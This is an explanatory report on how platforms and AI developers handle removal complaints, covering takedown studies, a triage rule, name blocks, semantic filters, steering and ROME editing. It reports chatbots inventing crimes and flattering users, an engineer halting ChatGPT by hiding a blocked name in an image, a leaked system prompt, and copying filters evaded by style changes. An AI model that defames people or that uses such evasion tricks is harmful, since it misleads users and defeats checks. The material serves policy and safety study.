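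X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images in the nudity group in three weeks and did not respond to the reports. In a pretest, reporting one copy of an image left identical copies online, even when the same account had posted them.

X's privacy form asks for an official ID, which its copyright form does not. The women in the reports did not exist, so there was presumably no genuine ID to submit, and X may have ignored some reports for lack of proof. But X never answered, so a real victim whose report lacked proof would not have known what was missing.

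The experiment's 25 copyright reports are also evidence of over-removal, because X granted all of them even though they came from fictional people with randomly generated street addresses. X apparently verified neither kind of claim and acted only on the copyright reports, where US law gave it a reason to.

Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, draws a similar conclusion in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, a University of Michigan news article published the day the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, so L is no longer close to zero for these images. Li thinks the pressure could work, but with some risk to other material. Under the law, victims must still search for the images, document them, report them, and start again when they appear on another site.

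Legal pressure works less well on hosts that are hard to sue. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tracks 70,502 web addresses that people had reported under US copyright law for showing intimate images published without consent. The hosts had removed only 4% after 48 hours and fewer than half after 60 days. Google took a median of 11.7 days to drop the pages from its search results. Performers protecting commercial material filed most of these reports, so private victims may have fared better or worse. The sites that private victims reported most often were small ones, not the large platforms, and many sites are outside the United States.

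Researchers know much less about under-removal than about over-removal. Keller notes in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society review that many people who studied takedowns had a particular interest in free expression, and she hopes for more data from victims of unlawful content. Valid complaints that companies ignore rarely end up in a public archive, so the shortage of evidence does not mean the problem is small.

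### Letting someone object

US copyright law relies on the uploader to correct mistakes by sending a formal objection, called a *counter-notice*. The hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed said the procedure was impractical and people rarely used it. Madigan and Hartline replied that nobody had measured how often people use it on sites with uploaded material. They added that it can favour the uploader, because a copyright owner who faces a false counter-notice has to file an expensive lawsuit or give up.

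Surveys suggest that many people would not object even if they thought a removal was wrong. Jon Penney (2019) asked 1,296 people to imagine that someone had used a legal complaint to remove their material. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken, and women were less willing than men to do so. About 75% said they would be less likely to write about certain topics afterwards. People often mispredict their own behavior, but a study of almost 10,000 Twitter accounts found a similar but smaller effect, with owners posting 3.2% fewer tweets after a takedown notice.

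People with something at stake may object more often than Penney's figure suggests. In a 2020 survey by the French culture ministry, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. About 32% of people with a blocked upload therefore got it back. The share of mistaken blocks was probably higher, because some of the 42% who did not object must have had good grounds to.

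Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a way to make wrongful removal more expensive for platforms. In their experiment, a creator could pay a deposit to appeal a removal to an independent body, and the platform had to cover the deposit if the creator won. The results suggest that platforms would then be less inclined to remove everything, more creators would object, and significantly more cases would reach the correct outcome.

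The invented figures above help explain why. If each wrongful removal cost the host $500 instead of $10, the host would still grant any complaint with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of being valid, which is a lenient standard. But it would now have a reason to investigate, because a $30 check that always found the truth would save the host money on average whenever a complaint had more than a 6% chance of being false.

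The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly. It lets users challenge a platform's removal of content before a certified outside body, free or for a small fee, and the platform pays that body's fees if the user wins. Both schemes depend on someone who knows about the removal and cares enough to contest it.

### Who objects when a developer blocks an answer

An AI answer has no uploader who could contest a block. If Anna Berg really had been convicted and now wanted to manage other people's savings, her future clients would have the best reason to object. But the chatbot's answers about her would omit the conviction, and they would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

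Search engines have a similar problem. IPWatchdog (2016) attributed the lack of counter-notices in the Google sample to the fact that a search engine takes down its own links and has no third party to alert. Critics used this to dismiss the sample as unrepresentative, but the lack of a third party also makes search the closest precedent for AI. In one respect a search engine's mistakes are easier to correct than an AI developer's, because the page still exists and its owner may notice the drop in visitors, while a blocked answer leaves nothing comparable.

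In the inequality, c is even smaller for an AI developer than for a host. L depends on where the complainant lives, because repeating a falsehood is far riskier for the developer under the German rulings than under American libel law. A developer that followed only its financial interest might therefore block far too much in Germany and ignore well-founded complaints from the United States.

In some ways, though, the developer has an easier job than a host. A host has to choose between two strangers who disagree about something that neither the host nor its software wrote. An AI developer's own system produced the accusation, so the developer can look for its basis. If the answer cites web pages, the developer can read them, as the Munich court expected Google to do. If it cites nothing and a search finds no record of Anna Berg's trial, the model probably made the accusation up. Many convictions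 never appear online, so this isn't proof, but in some countries she could settle the matter by sending an official certificate from the criminal records office.

A developer that finds no basis for an accusation should generally accept the complaint, even if it can't prove the accusation false. The host's usual excuse, that it cannot judge between two parties, does not apply because nobody is defending the accusation. If a credible newspaper did report the conviction, Volokh's exception for accurate reports applies, and Anna Berg should have to show the newspaper was wrong.

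Other facts, such as consent, are much harder to verify. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations on X in which users got the chatbot Grok to make intimate images from photographs of people. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the photograph, and in the other 1,469 the user presented that person as someone else. Most of the people pictured in the second group probably had not consented, but the researchers could not confirm this in any given case, or check whether the 57 users were telling the truth. A developer cannot tell from the request alone either. A complaint from the person in the picture shows that she does not consent now, so the developer only has to confirm who she is.

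The developer also has to confirm that its system produced the output, because screenshots of chatbots are easy to fake. Conversation logs can show this if the complainant was the user, but not if the output appeared in a stranger's private conversation. Failing to reproduce the output in a few attempts doesn't prove that the complainant made it up, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

### A triage rule

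The inequality that explains hosts' behaviour can also help a developer that wants to treat everyone affected fairly. It only has to count harm to people instead of costs to the company. Let h be the harm done each day if a valid complaint goes unanswered, and let c now be the harm done each day if the developer blocks an answer by mistake. A provisional block, put in place before the developer knows the truth, does more good than harm on average if

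q > c / (c + h).

If leaving a false accusation of fraud in place is 20 times as harmful as wrongly hiding a true one for a few days, the developer should provisionally block the answer when the complaint has more than about a 5% chance of being valid. Even in the Image Search sample, the worst described above, about 30% of complaints raised no serious questions, which is well above that threshold. If wrongly hiding a true answer is instead twice as harmful as leaving a false one in place, as it might be for a minister accused of bribery during an election, the threshold rises to 67%.

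Nobody can measure h and c precisely, but a developer can usually tell which is much larger. The table below applies the rule to some typical complaints, though individual cases will differ.

| Complaint about | What the developer can verify | Harm if a valid complaint waits | Harm if the block is a mistake | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a recognizable person | Identity, but often not consent at the time | Very high | Low | Block at once, then confirm identity |
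| Instructions that could get someone hurt | The danger, with an expert's help | Very high | Moderate | Block at once, then narrow the block |
| An invented crime by a private person | Cited pages and official records | High | Low, if the block covers only the accusation | Block provisionally, then check within days |
| Long passages from a novel | The copying, and usually the ownership | Moderate | Moderate | Compare the texts, then block |
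| Misconduct by a politician or large company | Published sources | Moderate | High | Check first, then correct any error |

How much evidence a complaint needs depends as much on the breadth of the block as on the kind of complaint. If Anna Berg turns out to be lying, a rule that only stops the chatbot from linking her to fraud does little damage. Stopping it from mentioning her at all would block far more legitimate output, so that requires much better evidence.

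The difficulty of checking a complaint mostly affects how long a provisional block should last. When the facts are easy to check, the developer can confirm or lift the block within days. When they are hard to check, the developer may be tempted to leave the block in place and forget about it, which lets a dishonest complainant get a permanent block with a claim nobody examined. Each provisional block should therefore have a review date, and the reviewer should have to give a reason for keeping it. The reviewer can keep a block because no source was found for the model's accusation, but not because the complainant hasn't written again.

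Developers should also keep a record of each sender's past complaints, given how much a single abuser distorted the Israeli figures. If someone's first ten complaints were false, developers should normally check the eleventh before acting on it, unless it concerns something that could get a person hurt. Only complaints that turned out to be false should count against a sender, since some people complain often because the chatbot often defames them.

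No uploader will contest a mistaken block, so the developer has to look for its own mistakes. It could pick 100 of each year's blocks at random and ask someone who did not handle the original complaints to argue for lifting each block. If 10 of the 100 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to tell whether the checks need improving. The reviewer should examine a random sample of refused complaints in the same way, because a person whose valid complaint was refused may be unable to afford a lawsuit or to find out how often the chatbot still repeats the accusation.

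## Blocking outputs without changing the model

Once a developer accepts Anna Berg's complaint, the quickest fixes are in the software around the model. The developer can turn off AI answers to certain questions, block her name, use a second model to check what each answer means, or remove or correct the web page the accusation came from.

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that already has the necessary software running.

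| Method | Time and cost | What it stops | What it misses | How a failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query switch | Minutes, almost free | Any AI answer to the listed questions | The same question in other words | A reworded question gets the old answer |
| Name or string block | Minutes, almost free | Any answer that contains the exact string | Initials, misspellings, answers that only use "she" | Harmless conversations break off with an error |
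| Meaning check | Days to write and test, then extra computing for each answer | The accusation in most wordings | Hints, unusual names, languages the checker handles badly | False answers look normal, and some harmless ones turn into refusals |
| Source correction | Minutes to exclude a page, often weeks to get its owner to correct it | Accusations that came from that page | Accusations from other pages or from the weights | The accusation returns with a different link or none |

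### Switching off the answer to certain questions

A query switch compares the user's question with a list before the model runs, and skips the AI answer if it finds a match. A search engine can then show its ordinary results, so users lose little, but a chatbot has nothing else to show and must send a fixed reply.

Google appears to have used such a switch in January 2026, after a Guardian investigation into AI Overviews about health. According to TechSpot, one overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of the right advice. Others gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the ranges depend on age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude from those ranges that they were healthy and put off seeing a doctor.

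On 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two questions, about the normal ranges for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed two days later that both searches returned only excerpts from ordinary results.

The Guardian also found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use a common abbreviation for liver function tests, still produced summaries at first. TechBriefly (2026) reports that TechCrunch tried these variations several hours after the Guardian's story appeared and got no summaries. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, an optional search feature that gives conversational answers.

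It isn't clear why the reworded searches stopped producing summaries. Google may have extended its list within hours of reading the story. But Google shows summaries for only some searches, and reporters made too few attempts to tell whether the summaries had gone or just become rarer. Storyboard18 notes that the Guardian's article was the top result for several of these searches by then, so the material available for a summary had changed too.

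Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals. It told Gizmodo that clinicians on its staff had gone through the examples and judged many of them free of errors, with reliable sites backing them up. Google also said it works on "broad improvements" where overviews lack context. This response doesn't fully address the complaint about liver tests, since accurate numbers can still mislead a patient they don't apply to. TechSpot reports that Google left some of the criticized summaries about cancer and mental health in place, saying they linked to reputable sources and included advice on when to seek expert help.

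Google's 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* said that the company does not fix searches "one by one" but makes changes that help with broad sets of them. The liver removals looked much like a one-by-one repair, at least for a few hours. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Google had acted only on the specific phrases the investigation flagged.

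The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, welcomed the removal but warned that it did not address the wider problem of AI Overviews on health. Google was still summarizing many health searches in August, when McPhee (2026) reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that the summaries were taking visitors away from charities. In November the British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information.

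A query switch works better for the liver questions than for questions about Anna Berg. If every summary of liver ranges leaves out the same context, Google loses little by switching them all off. But only 3% of the chatbot's answers about Anna Berg contain the false conviction, and the developer can't tell from a question whether its answer will be one of them. A switch for "Who is Anna Berg?" stops 40 of the 300 false answers a month. A switch for every question that contains her name stops nearly all of them, but also blocks the harmless answers.

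### Barring a name

A name block compares the model's output with a list of forbidden strings as the model writes, and interrupts the answer when it finds a match.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes ChatGPT starting to answer a question about him, deleting what it had written, and displaying "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended, and users had to open a new window to continue, according to Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024).

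Users soon found five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models.

OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name and that the company was working on a fix. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), OpenAI spokesman Metin Parlak said that the company did not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people "to protect their privacy". In these statements, OpenAI did not identify which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if any, or explain why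 the other names were on the list.

Reporters had to infer the rest, and their evidence is much better for some names than for others:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed the wrongdoing. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled the matter that April by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and it found his name breaking ChatGPT within months. This is the strongest case.
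- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had publicly complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a Washington Post article that never existed. He did not sue. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, writes that OpenAI never contacted him.
- Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had posted about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded to his request by barring his name.
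- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had never asked for a block. Nobody has found a convincing reason for his name or for that of David Faber, a television news anchor.
- "David Mayer" could refer to a British-based theatre historian whose name a Chechen rebel had used as an alias, or to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. De Rothschild denied making any request, and the historian had died in 2023.

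A legal threat can't be the whole explanation, because Ars Technica found that ChatGPT responded normally to the name of Mark Walters, who did sue. Techdirt objected to Ars Technica's claim to "know why" the names were on the list. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had never disputed his articles. His reply is good evidence about Hood, but we can infer little about the other names from OpenAI's silence.

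OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer within days. The other five names still caused errors in early December 2024. Jonathan Turley, one of the five, wrote that month that his block had already lasted more than a year. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and got the same error message. This seems to be the latest published test, and it covered only one of the five names, so it is unclear whether any of the blocks remain at the end of 2026. A review date, as proposed earlier, would have made someone at OpenAI reconsider Turley's block.

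The blocks affected many people who had never complained. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not get ChatGPT to sort a class list because it included a student called David Mayer. The blocks also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in faint type inside an image of a mathematical equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from summarizing it.

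If the developer bars the string "Anna Berg", no woman of that name, including the one who complained, can use the chatbot for her CV, her emails or anything else that includes her name. A user who asks for a summary of a meeting gets an error because an Anna Berg attended. If the rule also matches parts of longer names, it will block Hanna Berg and Anna Bergman. Either way, it misses "Anna M. Berg", "Ms Berg", and any answer that omits the name, such as "She has a conviction for fraud".

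A name block can also draw attention to the person it should protect. In 2024, reporters investigated why each name was blocked and repeated the accusations that ChatGPT had invented, though they made clear that these were false. Nobody would write such an article about Anna Berg. A landlord who asks about her and sees the chatbot delete its answer may well suspect that she has something to hide.

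Techdirt concluded that hard-coding names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but isn't a lasting solution. It is still defensible for a block that has to work within the hour and will be removed in a week. No hard-coded string can distinguish between people who share a name, and Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that developers need some way to do this.

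### Exact matching against copied text

Developers have also used string matching to prevent copying. The software keeps an index of protected text and blocks any output that matches it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind that met its goal of stopping the model from reproducing any of its training text word for word.

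The filter, which blocked only exact matches, did not stop the model from leaking the text. Prompts that asked for a slightly different style easily got around it, and sometimes the original prompts did too. A page from a novel is no longer an exact match if it is in capital letters or has a few words replaced with synonyms, but the novelist would probably still consider it the same text.

The experiment is old, and researchers seem to have published little since about the copyright filters in commercial chatbots, so outsiders can't tell how many still rely on exact matching. But a better model would not remove the weakness, because it is in the matching rule. A more capable model may even be better at restating a passage in a form the rule does not cover.

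### Checking what an answer means

A *semantic filter* uses a second model to check whether an answer contains the forbidden content in any wording. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a legal analysis of requests to erase personal data, contrasts filters that look for a full name with more sophisticated ones that may also catch other ways of referring to the person.

*ICCU* (2026) describes two ways to build such a check. In one, the developer gives a language model a list of names and a user's question, and has it answer yes or no to whether the question is about anyone on the list. Adding a person takes seconds, but the model has to run again for every question, and the list it reads keeps growing. In the other, the developer trains a small classifier on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a question. The classifier takes little compute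 to run, but the developer has to retrain it when new requests arrive.

Both versions check the question, so for Anna Berg they would work as a name block that tolerates misspellings. They would block questions about where she works. If she is an architect in Bergen, they would also miss "Which architects in Bergen have fraud convictions?", because the question does not name her, though the answer might.

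The developer would do better to check the answer. It could ask the second model, "Does this text state or imply that Anna Berg, the architect from Bergen, committed a crime or acted dishonestly?" This resembles Volokh's table of forbidden assertions, but compares meanings instead of strings. The check should catch "embezzlement" and the Norwegian version, and allow answers about her buildings. It can also distinguish her from other Anna Bergs if the answer contains enough detail. If the answer gives only a name and a conviction, neither the second model nor the reader can tell which Anna Berg it refers to, and the developer has good reason to withhold it.

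*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this approach on private information. The researchers had gpt-5.6-terra check finished answers for sensitive connections between facts. They told it who would receive each answer, why, and what kind of information was allowed. The filter suppressed the disclosures they measured, but it also caused more refusals on ordinary tasks. A developer handling a complaint can give equally explicit instructions because the complaint identifies the accusation. A general filter for "harmful claims about people" has no such guidance and would probably refuse more often.

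Some people would get worse protection than others. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) warns that OpenAI's tool for removing personal information can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials, and references that rely on titles. The tool can also remove places and ordinary nouns by mistake when the context is ambiguous. For someone named Anna Berg, the filter might miss "Fru Berg" ("Mrs Berg" in Norwegian) but delete the German word *Berg* where it means "mountain".

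Classifiers can also flag text that nobody has complained about. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on 257,210 sentences that had passed several filters for cleaning training data. Each classifier flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. For one of the three, Llama Guard, 34.7% of the flags were for intellectual property and 33.9% were for privacy, which the data-cleaning filters were not designed to detect. Some of the flags may be right, but a single sentence is rarely long enough to infringe a copyright, so many of the intellectual property flags are probably false alarms.

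The more traffic a check runs on, the more harmless answers it blocks by mistake. Suppose the check for Anna Berg catches 95% of the false accusations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers about her. Each month it then stops 285 of the 300 false answers and 97 of the 9,700 harmless ones, which is far better than a name block. But if the developer also ran it on 100 million answers about other subjects, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would block another 10,000 harmless answers. The developer should therefore use a fast string match to select conversations that mention anyone called Berg, and run the meaning check only on those.

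Timing is another difficulty because chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, while a second model may need a whole sentence or paragraph to judge the meaning. The developer can hold back the text until the check is complete, which makes the chatbot feel slower. The developer can also delete the text afterwards, as ChatGPT did with David Mayer, but the user may already have read the accusation.

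### Removing or correcting a source

When a system retrieves web pages before answering, the developer can exclude a page so that its text never reaches the model. Of the four methods, only this one can remove a cause of the falsehood.

Google's 2024 blog post describes an AI Overview for the search "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost no serious website discusses this question, and the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Other overviews repeated jokes from discussion forums, such as the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and user-written material as sources. That covers many more searches than a rule about rocks would, but it also excludes some good advice, since Google says forums are often a great source of first-hand information.

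Later evidence contradicts the same post's claim that top web results back up what AI Overviews show, so they generally don't make things up. In the Munich case, some of the accusations against the publishers appeared on none of the linked pages. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) also cites a study that found overviews regularly include facts their cited sources do not support. When no page contains an accusation, the developer can't stop it by removing a page.

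The developer can test whether the suspected page causes the accusation by running the question repeatedly with and without that page. If the accusation appears in 3% of answers, the test needs about 100 runs with the page and 100 without it. If the accusation appears in several of the runs with the page and in none without it, the page is probably the cause.

Even then, removing the page may be the wrong remedy. Suppose a local newspaper accurately reported the fraud conviction of a different Anna Berg, and the chatbot confused the two women. Excluding the article would protect the woman who complained, but it would also hide a true report from people asking about the other. The developer could instead add a note to the indexed article identifying which Anna Berg it is about, then test whether the model still confuses them. If the article is wrong, Anna Berg should ask the newspaper to correct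 it, but the chatbot may keep using its stored copy until the developer replaces it.

Website owners are also getting more control over what these systems retrieve. Maxwell (2026), in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*, reported in June that Google would test a setting that lets owners withdraw their sites from AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search results. The setting will not help Anna Berg unless the owner of the offending site uses it. It could also make some answers worse, because if charities that are losing visitors to AI summaries withdrew their pages, Google would have to answer health questions from the remaining sources.

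## Changing the model's behaviour

A developer that changes how the model responds may get it to answer a question about Anna Berg correctly, whereas a filter can only withhold a false answer. The change may also work for wordings of the question that nobody thought to put in a filter. It can be as small as one sentence of plain English or as large as a new set of weights.

### Adding an instruction

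The smallest change is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Do not state or imply that Anna Berg, the architect from Bergen, has a criminal record." To write it, the developer needs only the accusation and enough detail to identify her. Writing or deleting the line takes minutes.

In 2026, OpenAI used an instruction to limit its models' habit of mentioning goblins. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which tells the programming tool Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company added the instruction because it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

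An instruction is only more text for the model to take into account, so the model may not follow it. It can also leak, as happened when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce excessive flattery and someone extracted both the old and new versions (Willison, 2025). A system prompt that listed every complainant would give anyone who extracted it a list of names and accusations. The developer can reduce this risk, and keep the prompt short, by having ordinary software add the line about Anna Berg only when her name comes up.

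One complaint is also a weak basis for choosing the wording. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) describes a system that writes a new instruction for one of its components only after at least five failures of the same type. It then tests the instruction on other examples, because success on the failures that prompted it is little evidence that it generalizes. The developer can collect five failures without further complaints from Anna Berg, since at a rate of 3%, about 170 attempts should produce five false answers.

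### Learning a prefix

Before a model processes a prompt, the software converts each word fragment into a vector, a list of about 4,000 numbers in a model like Llama-2-7B. A written instruction can use only the vectors that correspond to real word fragments. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction by placing 50 extra vectors, called a *prefix*, in front of every prompt and training the numbers in them directly. They kept the model's own weights frozen. The prefix contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the size of Llama-2-7B.

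The method needs a safer *reference model* to imitate. It uses only this model's answers, so the reference model can come from another company and have a different design. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the reference model answers each training prompt x. Call its answer y, made up of the fragments y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the prefix P to minimize

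L₁(P) = −Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every fragment of every answer. The loss falls as the patched model assigns more probability to what the reference model wrote. The researchers started from the vectors for a short written instruction to be safe, which worked much better than starting from random numbers.

The second stage, *direct preference optimization*, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a good answer g from the reference model and a bad answer b from the unpatched model. It compares how much the prefix has raised the probability of each:

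r = log[p_patched(g) / p_original(g)] − log[p_patched(b) / p_original(b)]

L₂(P) = −log σ(βr), averaged over all pairs.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. A prefix that changes neither probability has r = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If a prefix favours the good answer enough to make r = 20, the loss drops to 0.13. For the toxicity experiment, the researchers kept only pairs in which the good answer was acceptably clean and the bad one was clearly worse.

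The first stage alone produced fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, while the second alone reduced toxicity but made the writing worse. The table shows some results for both stages together and for a short written instruction such as "Generate safe responses."

| Problem and measure | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
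| Toxicity: prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Gender bias: sentences with a gendered word | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusal: harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

On Llama-2-7B, the prefix produced far less toxicity than the reference model it imitated, probably because the researchers trained it on the least toxic of 25 reference answers to each prompt. The written instruction did poorly throughout, but the models were small and the instruction was vague. A specific instruction about Anna Berg would probably work better in a current commercial chatbot.

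Some of the scores overstate how well the prefix works. The refusal test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have scored 0%. In the bias experiment, Vicuna-7B with the prefix continued "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" in nearly the same way, describing a sociable person who enjoys travel and never returning to colours or collections. This counts as a success under the bias score because the text contains no "he" or "she". The model's underlying preference between male and female pronouns also changed much less than its wording. For Vicuna-13B, the measure of this preference fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14.

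Training the prefix took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time, and a developer can undo the patch by leaving the vectors out. The file is 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the whole model, so a developer could send it to other companies that run the same model on their own computers. A change to the developer's own system prompt would not reach those companies.

But a prefix corrects a whole policy area, such as toxicity, rather than a single output. The method needs hundreds of prompts and a model that already handles them well, but Anna Berg's complaint supplies only one bad answer. A developer also can't simply make one prefix per complaint and combine them. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix with a bias prefix, the share of prompts with a toxic answer went back up to 100%, from 43% with the toxicity prefix alone. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then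 on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, gave 58%. The method makes more sense when many people complain about the same kind of behaviour.

### Steering internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its *activations*, for each word fragment. *Activation steering* adds another vector to these numbers while the model is running. To find a direction for refusal, for example, a developer can run the model on prompts that it refuses and similar prompts that it answers, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. If h is the model's activation vector and v is this difference, steering replaces h with

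h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. As *GAPS* (2026) notes, this requires no training of the weights and adds little computing cost.

If the developer always adds v, the model may refuse everything. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method, CAST, that adds it only under a condition. CAST uses a second vector, c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the patch. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, it adds v only if the *cosine similarity* between h and c exceeds a threshold:

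(h · c) / (|h| |c|) > threshold.

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results depend heavily on settings such as the threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful variants but also more benign neighbours.

CAST checks the condition once, on the prompt, and if the prompt meets it, steers every word of the answer. It would therefore be poorly suited to stopping an accusation that appears in answers to harmless-looking questions. Newer methods adjust the steering more finely. Canesse and colleagues describe AdaSteer, which scales the added vector according to how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer, which learns limits meant to protect ordinary answers. *GAPS* checks at each step of the answer whether each number in the activations needs steering.

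After a complaint about bomb-making instructions, the developer can write variants of the request and a matching set of harmless chemistry questions, and use both to compute steering vectors. It could probably prepare the vectors in a day, and can switch them off at once. However, the developer needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API usually lacks. A refusal direction also can't correct a factual error. It could stop the chatbot from answering questions about Anna Berg, but couldn't make it answer correctly that she has no conviction.

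### Editing a stored fact

*Knowledge editing* changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in, and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activations, one layer and position at a time. Restoring those in one middle layer, at the last fragment of the name, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Further tests pointed to the *feed-forward* part of the middle layers, which processes each position in the text separately.

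Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory. The matrix maps a vector k that represents a subject (the *key*) to a vector v that represents facts about that subject (the *value*), so Wk ≈ v. The aim is to give one key, k₀, a new value, v₀, while changing the values of all other keys as little as possible.

Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Assume that training found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

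WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix W′ should also keep this error small, but it must satisfy W′k₀ = v₀ exactly. The standard way to minimize something under such a constraint is to add a vector of unknowns, Λ, and minimize

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k₀ − v₀).

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk₀ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W removes VKᵀ. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(W′ − W)C = Λk₀ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ.

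To find Λ, multiply both sides by k₀ and use W′k₀ = v₀:

Λ = (v₀ − Wk₀) / ((C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk₀).

The change to W is "rank-one", meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. The developer doesn't need the original training data, because C depends only on the keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

The formula also shows which other subjects the edit will affect. For any other key k, the output changes by (v₀ − Wk₀) multiplied by

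s = (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

For k₀, s is 1, so it gets the full change. If C is the identity matrix and k₀ = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) gets none of the change and the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it. If the model represents Hanna Berg much as it represents Anna Berg, an edit for one will partly affect the other.

ROME computes k₀ by running the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the results. It finds v₀ by searching for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer while keeping its predictions for a phrase like "Anna Berg is a" close to what they were. Once C is available, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. A developer who has kept the two vectors can easily reverse the edit by subtracting their product from the edited weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edited weights can also reveal which layer and what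 kind of fact someone changed.

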